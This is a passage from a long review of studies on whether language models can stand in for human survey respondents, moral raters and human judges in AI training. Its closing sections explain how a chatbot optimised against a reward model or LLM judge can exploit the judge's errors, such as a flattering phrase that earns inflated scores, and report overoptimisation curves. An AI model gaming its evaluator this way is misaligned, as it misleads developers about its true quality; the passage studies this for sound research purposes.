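Correlations can also be calculated across one person's answers to different questions, and these are usually much higher. Nearly everybody rates certain statements above others, so a model that gives everyone the same typical answers will correlate well with each person without being able to tell people apart. Park and colleagues calculated correlations this way for personality traits. Their demographic twins reached 0.73, but the twins' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as assigning everyone the sample average. Peng and colleagues note that the high correlations in the first version of Park's study were also calculated this way, so they can't be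 compared with 0.197.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors and found five:

1. Twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the model's answers without any personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real person's answers (0.252).
2. They relied on stereotypes. Twins with all the data were closer still to twins with only demographic facts (0.132).
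3. They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. They had ideological leanings. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
5. They were too rational. Twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to avoid common errors of judgement.

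The last distortion had an exception. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the famous result was in the model's training data.

The first two distortions are harder to interpret, because good statistical predictions would have them too. If the available information correlates with people's answers at 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. They also stay much closer to the group average than to most individuals. The lack of variety therefore doesn't show that the twins are bad at predicting individuals.

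With more informative data, a twin can agree more with the real person than with a generic simulation given no information about them. Park and colleagues found that demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. Twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. The richer data also raised the spread of answers from 70% to 87% of the human level, but it did not make the twins any less rational in the economic games.

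Park's retest suggests that accuracy may also vary across groups partly because people in some groups are less likely to give the same answer when asked again. With the most detailed twins, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups, while people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points.

### From one part of a survey to another

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a person's answers on some topics predict their answers on others. Despite the title, all the questions came from one survey of 1,206 people, conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open-weight models received five demographic facts about each respondent and their answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 more. The prompt also showed how answers were distributed in the population.

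The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1% of answers exactly. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, predicted 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents' answers to the same questions. Ku and colleagues describe the model as reaching roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy, but always choosing the most common answer reaches 80% of the forest's accuracy (46.6% correct). The model's improvement over that baseline was a little under half of the forest's. The model was not trained on other respondents' answers to the target questions, but its prompt included the share of people who gave each answer, which nobody would have for a truly new question.

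Accuracy depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Average of the three models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Government's handling of COVID-19 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Interest in the presidential election | 51.5% | 59.5% |
| Economic outlook | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for the governing party | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Independence or unification with China | 23.3% | 56.1% |

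The models did best where party loyalty largely determines the answer. The last two questions had 11 answer options, which makes an exact match harder, but the forest did well on the sovereignty question, so the number of options can't explain the models' result there. A score of 56% with 11 options suggests that many respondents chose the same answer, probably the midpoint. Two of the three models predicted more widely spread answers than respondents gave, so they may have relied too heavily on people's other political views.

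Ku and colleagues suggest that the sovereignty scale combines several attitudes that are hard to infer from other answers. They also considered whether safety training makes models evasive on such a sensitive subject, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the models' tendency to refuse requests raised one model's accuracy on the question from 12.0% to 18.5% and lowered another's from 28.2% to 18.6%.

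### Why the interview and Columbia results differ

Other publications repeat both results. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's AI strategy, cites the 85%. Gupta (2026), in the *Science News* article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, writes that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

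The different ways of measuring accuracy explain little of the disagreement. The studies can be compared by how much personal data closes the gap between the accuracy of a generic prediction and the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Park's twins with the most detailed personal data closed two thirds of this gap, improving from 59.3% to 72.8%, where people's own consistency was 79.5%. The Columbia twins improved from 0.734 to 0.748. The same panel's retest accuracy was about 0.82 on earlier questions. If that also holds for the new outcomes, the Columbia twins closed only a sixth of the gap.

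Park and colleagues also report a correlation, which is more comparable to Columbia's measure. On questions with ordered answers, it was 0.64 for the twins built from the most data and 0.76 for people retaking the same questions. Their method estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, which tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation, but hardly by enough to explain the gap between 0.64 and Columbia's 0.2.

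The baselines differ more. Park's demographic twins used five facts about each person, while Columbia's used 14, including religion, income, marital status and employment. Columbia's baseline therefore already included some of what Park's interviews added. This helps explain why Columbia's demographic twins were hard to beat, but not why a prompt with 500 of a person's answers did so little better than an empty one.

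Newer models are not the explanation either. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Opus 5.5, the demographic and interview twins each improved by about 4 points, so the interview still added about 9 points.

It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the personal data comes from an interview or a questionnaire, since Park's survey twins did as well as the interview twins. How closely the data relates to the question matters more. Park's survey twins, for instance, had to predict a person's view of sex before marriage from a prompt that included that person's view of sex between young teenagers. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about luxury goods and news stories from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

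Park's economic games are the best evidence that the questions themselves explain the difference, because they used the same people, transcripts and model as the survey. The most detailed twins missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. A two-hour life story apparently does little to help predict how much of $5 somebody will give to a stranger.

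Statistical models trained on people's real answers support the same conclusion. At Columbia, Peng and colleagues trained one for each outcome, using the same 500 answers about each person. Even when trained on 650 people, these models had a correlation below 0.29, and the twins did as well as models trained on about 180 people. In Park's study, a similar model got 72.6% of the survey answers right, almost the same as the most detailed twins. So the twins in both studies used a good part of the predictive information in the personal data, but the Columbia data contained much less information about the answers being predicted than Park's did.

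Three of the researchers behind Park's study co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after designing the study and collecting the data. The Columbia data is public, but Park's interviews are private, so outsiders can't rebuild the twins made from them. On an unfamiliar subject, twins should perform about as well as Columbia's did, unless the personal data covers something closely related.

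### Predicting a change of mind

None of these tests measures whether an argument would change a particular person's mind, which Leike's simulated panels would have to predict. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but the poster had marked only one of them. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

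The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching judgements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50% and the models judged 54 to 59% of the replies correctly.

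Changing the prompt affected the type of error more than the number of errors. When answering as the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. All eight models accepted replies less often as observers.

The models had no information about the posters beyond the post itself, so this was not a test of digital twins. The study also did not compare the models with human readers, who might have found the task hard too. Some of the labels are wrong, since an unmarked reply may have helped to change the poster's mind later in the discussion.

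The models agreed with one another more than with people, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because they all read the same text and lacked the poster's private reasons. But they also shared a bias towards replies that reused the post's vocabulary, whereas replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time, while the models judged them persuasive 24% of the time, though only about 1% of replies were purely emotional. A majority vote among several models would probably keep these errors, because the models share them.

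## Newly written and reworded questions

A model can match people's answers to a familiar question either by working out from the meaning what people would think or by returning the verdict that usually goes with the wording. A high score on the original question doesn't show which it did. Researchers can test this by changing a word or two so that the meaning shifts a lot but the text stays almost the same. People's answers should then change, while a model that relies on wording should keep giving its original answer. Researchers have also tried writing questions from scratch.

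### A near-perfect match on published scenarios

For *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short descriptions of good and bad acts, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. The descriptions came from five published papers. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Dillion and colleagues checked for memorised scenarios but still called the finding "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on whether somebody acted on purpose, caused damage, or hurt a vulnerable victim, which the text makes obvious. The model did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

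A model can also reach a correlation this high more easily when the acts range from rescue to cruelty, since it only has to get the broad order right. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test by Matthew Grizzard with 60 situations and 940 raters. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations, mostly because the models' ratings were too extreme.

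### Changing the meaning but not the words

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly altered 30 of the same scenarios, in one case by a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

| Act (original / altered) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
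|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself / food for one's children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

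Between the original and altered items, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 70B's moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, the version of Llama trained on human choices, by 1.25. Every model's correlation with people's ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original items to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones, where Centaur did no better than the ordinary Llama.

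GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the altered items correlated with people's at 0.53. Its ratings of the original items predicted people's views of the altered ones almost as well, at 0.52, so showing it the new wording barely improved the predictions. Llama's predictions improved a little, from 0.55 to 0.64. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar strings of text and not to similar meanings. That conclusion is too strong even for their own data, since GPT-4o-mini's ratings did become much more lenient when the cats were changed to rats.

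### Whether the altered questions were fair

Some of the altered items describe very odd acts, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or offering to help a neighbour paint his dog. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, argue that people have no stable opinion of such acts for a model to match. The researchers wrote their own altered versions of 72 scenarios, changing how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was deliberate, and collected ratings from 727 Americans.

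| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The models' average error rose by 0.08 points from the original to the altered versions, which was not significant. On Schröder's items it rose by 1.08 points. People also found Schröder's altered items more confusing (2.70, against 1.58 for the new ones) and disagreed more about them. After adjusting for both confusion and disagreement, Dillion and colleagues estimated the rise at 0.44 points, which was no longer significant.

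This weakens Schröder's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the original gap could still be there in full. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove part of what the test is meant to measure, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, because people disagree about hard questions as well as unclear ones. The question about freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is not confusing. People disagreed about it, but with nearly 190 raters per version, their average is uncertain by only about 0.2 points, and GPT-4o-mini missed it by more than 5.

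Confusing items could explain why GPT-4o-mini did badly on one set of altered items and well on the other. Another possible explanation is that Schröder's changes often turned a bad act into a neutral or good one. People rated 8 of the 14 bad acts as neutral or good after the change. If a change leaves a cruel act cruel, a model's ratings will still correlate well with people's even if they don't reflect the change. The best test would be to check, for each pair of original and altered items, whether the model's rating moves when people's ratings do. Dillion and colleagues compared the size of the errors instead.

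Both teams also asked the models to rate the acts directly, rather than to say how most people would rate them. A model might do better if asked how most people would rate the acts.

The newest model in either test is GPT-5, from August 2025, which newer models have long since overtaken. A related experiment included a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), 142 people and 46 models answered simple questions about cause and effect, some of which differed by one word. For example, if Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer but soup on the table gets colder, and both people and models often missed this. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Because these two models were more accurate than people, they were less like them, and a much smaller model that scored 61% predicted people's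 errors best.

So a rewording test needs human answers to the altered question. Without them, a researcher who assumes that people notice the change in meaning may mark a model down for a mistake that people also make. The result also suggests that better models will stop missing these changes, but their answers won't necessarily get closer to people's. These questions had right answers, though, and the same may not be true for moral opinions.

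### Choosing between invented lives

The most impressive result with newly written material comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). By November 2022, before language models were widely used, a research assistant had written 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, covering work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, paired the stories, and asked a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before anyone had published the human results, so it can't have learned them.

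Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a random person's choice more often, 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

It can do this without simulating anyone in particular. People differ in what they want, and they are also inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. From these figures Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and that on an average pair 80% of people truly prefer one story and 20% the other. The share who actually pick the more popular story is then

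0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

A model that always picked the more popular story in a pair would match a random person's choice 71% of the time. Another person does worse because personal taste and random error also affect their choices, and neither helps to predict a stranger's. Neither affects GPT-5.4's choices much. It repeated its choice at least 92% of the time, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs, with a standard error of about 12 points.

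Polling several people removes much of the same noise. By the study's estimates, a majority vote of five people would match a sixth person's choice about 66% of the time, the same as GPT-5.4's immediate answer. A vote of seven would reach 67%, just short of the model's answer after reasoning.

The model seems to have learned what Americans typically want but not much about how individuals differ. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve when it was given the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, with or without their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work and risk. This fits the weak results for digital twins on unfamiliar subjects.

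The study also includes a kind of rewording test, since changing an age at death from 62 to 88 alters only two characters in a long text. GPT-5.4 responded in the same direction as people to every detail the researchers varied, but the size of its response was less reliable. Its immediate answers implied a value of longer life, relative to income, about 45% higher than people's, a difference within the margin of error. Its reasoned answers implied a value 2.3 times as high as people's, which was outside the margin of error. Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing the trade-off between income and length of life behind them. An economist estimating how much people value a year of life would be misled by choosing the version that predicts more choices.

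These were new stories about familiar subjects. Novels, obituaries and online forums contain many comparisons of careers, marriages and early deaths, so the study is strong evidence that a model can handle new items but weak evidence about new topics. Even topics that people have already written about can be harder to predict than the results on moral scenarios suggest. Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 36 questions about family and gender roles from a 32-country survey released after the model's training data ended. The model's predicted averages for each country and question correlated with the real averages at only 0.60. Its squared error was more than three times as large for Japan as for the United States.

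### Inference, memory or stereotype

A correct answer to an old question could come from remembered results, reasoning about the respondent, or a stereotype of the respondent's group. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tried to find out which in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft whose abstract mentions 18 models but whose main table lists 30. Each model answered 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to a large 2021 US election survey. Shor and colleagues chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure all the models had training data from that year.

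The models don't seem to have answered by recalling published results. If they had, their overall figures should have been close to those results, but the median error per question ranged from 6.5 to 23 percentage points. This doesn't rule out that the models had memorized the results, because a model that simulates one voter at a time may have no way to use a national total.

The models captured some differences between individuals, mostly those linked to party. The best model matched 72% of people's answers, while always giving the majority's answer would have matched about 57%. When Shor and colleagues compared which traits predicted the real and simulated answers, they found that the models relied heavily on party and used the other traits much less accurately.

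The errors this causes can cancel out when groups are combined. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 10 points across all respondents, but 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Shor and colleagues say that models do much worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo don't support this, because the error for Black Republicans (27 points) was slightly smaller than for Republicans in general.

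Stereotyping and inference are hard to separate when a model predicts opinions from party. Party is a good clue to what Americans think about abortion or border walls, so a model that uses it is making a sensible inference, though an exaggerated one. On a new question where the parties have no position, the model may use party in the same way and predict a partisan divide that doesn't exist.

### Changes that should make no difference

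A good simulation should also give stable estimates when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different random orders. Depending on the order, estimated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Across the 30 questions, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 6 to 20 percentage points.

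Those ranges overstate the usual variation because they compare the two most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4 points, so most orders gave similar results. Some of the variation may also come from random sampling rather than the order. If a model draws 200 answers at random from an even split, the result varies with a standard deviation of 3.5 points even when the prompt stays the same. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the order.

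The life-story study also found order effects in GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. People slightly favoured whichever story they read first. The model's immediate answers favoured the second story, about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. When the model reasoned before answering, it favoured the first story, 1.7 times as strongly as people did. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers would remove most of this bias, but would take twice as many queries.

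Researchers can't cancel every such effect, because a prompt has too many features to vary. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that even formatting instructions can change a model's output dramatically. A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the one that fits the hypothesis could unintentionally get a false result. Choosing the prompt before seeing the answers prevents this. Reporting results for several prompts shows how much the choice of prompt matters, though the results may all share the same error.

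Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. In tests by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings had almost no relation to how far they were from people's (a correlation of −0.02). GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (0.81). A researcher could therefore use it to find badly written questions before a survey, but not to find which of its own ratings are wrong.

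## Models in place of human raters in AI training and evaluation

AI developers also use predicted human judgements to train and evaluate chatbots. Errors can do more harm here than in a simulated survey, because a chatbot in training can learn to exploit them.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model learns from human raters who compare pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts which reply a rater will choose:

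P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that the rater picks it, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, without asking the raters again.

An LLM judge needs no training of this kind. The developer shows an ordinary language model one or two replies and a description of a good reply, then asks it to score the reply or choose between the two. Many developers break the description into a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge answers "True" or "False" for each criterion, and a "True" earns the reply that criterion's points. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes how developers first used rubrics to evaluate systems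 and later to train them. It also lists common faults in rubrics, such as overlapping criteria, missing criteria and criteria that reward worse replies.

Reward models are usually meant to predict which answer raters will prefer, while judges are usually meant to assess which answer is better. Suppose a medical chatbot writes a short correct answer and a long, confident, wrong one, and 70% of lay raters prefer the long one. A perfect reward model would score the long answer 0.85 points higher, the gap that predicts a 70% preference. A perfect judge of medical accuracy would choose the short answer and disagree with most of the raters. Agreement with raters therefore shows how well a model predicts preferences, but shows how well it judges quality only if the raters judge quality well themselves.

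Developers began using AI feedback as a training signal around the time of the first chatbots trained on human preferences. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on the method by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model read written principles and chose the less harmful of two replies, a job human raters had done before. In an early and influential result from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

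### Agreement between judges and raters

Researchers who use an LLM judge now often check it on a small sample that people have also rated. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts for this check. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators, who looked for undesirable behaviour in chatbot replies, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used two experts, who classified how chatbots respond when a user disagrees. All three report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

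| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws: validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Scientific laws: structure | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Scientific laws: memorisation | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Undesirable behaviour in a reply | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Response to a user's disagreement | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The model judges did about as well as another person on every task, and did worse on tasks where people disagreed more. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found the same pattern in ratings of AI-written explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Model judges and people agreed well on whether the explanation was accurate (0.86) and well described (0.75). They agreed less on whether the plan for testing it was sound (0.48), where people also agreed less with each other.

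These figures probably overstate how well model judges agree with humans in general. Researchers run such checks to justify a judge they want to use, and they may not publish the checks that fail. Verdicts can also depend on the choice of judge. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen judge matched human verdicts on 81% of 100 short outputs, but GPT-5.4 matched the Qwen judge on only 73%.

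A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other still can't replace a group of them. Suppose three raters each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. A model with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of theirs, also agrees with each rater 68% of the time. But a majority vote of the three raters is right about 90% of the time, while the model may repeat the same mistake if asked three times.

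### Agreement with which people?

SummEval is a public collection of 1,600 computer-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared both sets of ratings with scores from Qwen2.5 models used as judges. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

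Random carelessness among the crowdworkers can't explain why the judge's ratings barely correlated with theirs, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four. The judge's weakness can't explain it either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowdworkers close to zero.

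The crowdworkers seem to have rated something other than the quality of each system's summaries. Differences between the 16 systems explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article instead. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so a noise ceiling would not have revealed the problem.

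The experts had seen one another's scores before their second round of ratings, which probably raised their agreement. A single expert correlated with the other two at 0.76, so the judge's 0.55 may be closer to an independent expert's performance than the gap between those figures suggests. Narayanan tested only one data set and one family of models. Still, whether the judge looked useful would have depended on which raters the researcher had hired.

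### The novelty of research ideas

AI systems that propose scientific ideas often use a judge to pick out the new ones. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested such judges on 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty, and converted their ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Each judge read a summary of the idea and the abstracts of related papers, then gave a score and explained it.

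The seven judges gave mostly 3s and 4s, and none gave a 1 to any idea that reviewers had rated 1. The best, GPT-5, got 17.2 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each of the five scores equal weight. Picking scores at random would get about 18. GPT-5 missed the reviewers' score by 0.93 points on average, while answering 3 every time would have missed by 0.86.

The judges matched the reviewers much more closely in their reasons than in their scores. GPT-5's explanations contained about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. But GPT-5 also made many points that the reviewers had not, and a judge that lists every possible point will include the reviewers' points without identifying which one decided their judgement. Other language models condensed the reviewers' comments and compared them with the judges' explanations,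 so the measured similarity depends partly on those models' judgement.

Missing information may explain some of the failure. The reviewers read whole papers and rated the novelty of the results as well as the method, but the summaries covered only the problem, the aim and the approach. That could lower accuracy, though it doesn't obviously explain why the judges avoided the ends of the scale.

Newer models had the same tendency. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best had a macro F1 of 17.1. It then tested a method that uses an open model's internal state instead of its answer. The model reasons about the idea in words, and a simple classifier, trained on about 1,100 of the reviewers' scores, predicts the score from the model's internal state at the end of that reasoning. This raised macro F1 to between 20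 and 25, on average 22% above the best alternative for each model. Schopf and colleagues conclude that models hold more accurate beliefs about novelty than they express. However, part of the gain may come from the classifier learning how ICLR reviewers use the scale, and 25 is still a low score.

A judge that gives almost everything a middling score is not much use, but it favours nobody in particular. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a more worrying error. They gave models the background literature of recent computer science papers and asked them to write research questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges compared the question from the published paper with the best of five from GPT-5.5, and chose the less obvious one. The experts did not know which question was which.

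| Rater | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, while an expert and a judge agreed in only 22 to 40%. These percentages depend heavily on each rater's overall leaning. Given the leanings in the table, the experts would agree about half the time by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.2, compared with around 0.05 between experts and judges. The experts therefore often disagreed with each other about individual questions too. The clearest difference between the two groups is that the experts leaned towards the human authors and the judges towards GPT-5.5.

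The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced broader questions, the judge's score for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46 out of 3. The judge apparently gave questions lower scores for being broad, although the experts wanted broader questions.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used two experts and 50 cases, all from computer science. The authors' questions also came from published, well-cited papers, so an expert might have recognised some. Even so, a developer who trained a system to score well with these model judges would risk getting more of the narrow questions that the experts disliked.

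### An easier task: rating images

Model judges can do far better. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators can follow rules invented for the test, such as a symbol that means "rain". Gemini 3 Pro rated each image 0, 1 or 2 for following the rule, keeping objects consistent and looking realistic. On 100 images from two generators, its ratings correlated at about 0.96 with those of five human experts and differed from theirs by an average of between 0.06 and 0.11 points.

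For every task, people had written down what a correct image should contain, so the judge only had to compare the image with that description. A judge of novelty has no such description, because nobody can write one for an idea whose value is still unknown. The wide range of the material probably also raised the correlation, as it did for ratings of moral scenarios.

When An and colleagues replaced Gemini with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, the best generator's overall score fell from 57 to 48 out of 100, but the ranking of the generators hardly changed. Researchers can use such a judge to compare systems, but not to measure how good each one is.

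### Choosing the best of 100

All of these tests use outputs that nobody has selected for scoring well with the judge, but developers do select outputs this way. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 3.5.

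Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that divides this score into quality and error. When both have a mean of 0, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is error. The winner's true quality is about 1.8, while a perfect judge would have picked an output with a quality of 2.5. The judge's errors average zero over all 100 outputs, but the winner is likely to be one the judge overrated.

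Selection still helps in this example, and a larger n always helps more. That depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors are more common. For example, suppose another judge scores outputs perfectly, except that it adds 10 points for a certain flattering phrase that appears at random in 1% of them. The variance of this judge's errors (0.99) and the correlation between its scores and quality (0.71) are almost the same as before.

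| Outputs to choose from | Winner's quality, perfect judge | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

The second judge is better for picking from 10 outputs, because the phrase seldom appears. With 100 outputs, the phrase appears at least once 63% of the time, and an output that contains it wins whatever its quality, so choosing from more outputs makes the result worse. With 1,000 outputs, several will usually contain the phrase, and quality recovers somewhat because the judge can choose the best of those. If the errors had no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, quality would not recover. Larger sets of outputs would contain larger errors, and the winner's expected quality would eventually fall to that of an output picked at random.

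### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of replies. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and scored the results with the large one, treating its scores as correct.

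They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

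The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how soon exploiting the errors outweighs the gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, the true score falls while the small model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

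Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce a falling curve, as the example above shows. Either the errors had a different distribution or something else caused the fall.

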